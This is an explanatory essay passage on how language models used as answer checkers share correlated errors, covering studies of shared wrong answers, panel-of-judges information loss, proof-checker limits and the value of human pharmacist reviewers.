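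*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how far real models are from making independent errors. On one large set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, two models that erred at random would do so a third of the time. The study also used one model to mark another's answers. The marker accepted wrong answers that it would also have given, so it overrated weaker models, especially those from the same company. It underrated better models because it marked some of their right answers as wrong.

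Using models from several companies helps less than using independent judges would. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine leading models from seven families judge how two sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The nine provided about as much information as two independent judges. The panel's accuracy was 8 to 22 percentage points lower than it would have been if the votes were independent, and the best single model did at least as well as the panel. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap.

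A larger panel wouldn't solve this. If the errors of *n* judges have an average correlation of *r*, the panel is equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent judges, by a standard formula. Nine judges are equivalent to two when *r* is about 0.44, and at that correlation even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only about 2.3.

Kohli's task differs from checking a dose or a contract. Each item had labels from 100 people, and many such items are ambiguous, so some of the models' shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that most people didn't choose. Errors could be less correlated where answers are clearly right or wrong, though the multiple-choice results suggest that some correlation remains.

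Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it doesn't matter if a language model makes up nonsense while writing a proof, because the proof checker will reject an invalid proof and make the model try again. A proof checker is a small program that follows fixed rules, so it doesn't share the model's blind spots. An expert or a calculator can likewise confirm a counterexample without relying on the model. But the proof checker doesn't check whether the specification is right. If a model has wrongly learned that a syrup comes in only one strength, it can write that error into both the program and the specification, and the checker will accept the proof.

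For outputs that nobody can prove right, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* recommends measuring how each checker performs on each model it checks, using questions with known answers. Experts have to supply those answers, but a few hundred could show that a checker accepts too many of a particular chatbot's wrong answers. The company could then choose another checker or correct its estimate of the error rate. It would have to repeat the measurement when either model changed.

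Human reviewers share blind spots too. Pharmacists learn from the same textbooks, and two tired reviewers may skip the same paragraph. But a pharmacist is valuable alongside nine AI checkers because her mistakes are likely to differ from theirs. If all nine approve an answer about a child's medicine that never asks what else the child takes, a tenth AI checker probably will too. If the company sends the pharmacist only the answers the checkers disagree on, she will never see that one, so she should spend some of her hours on answers they all approved.
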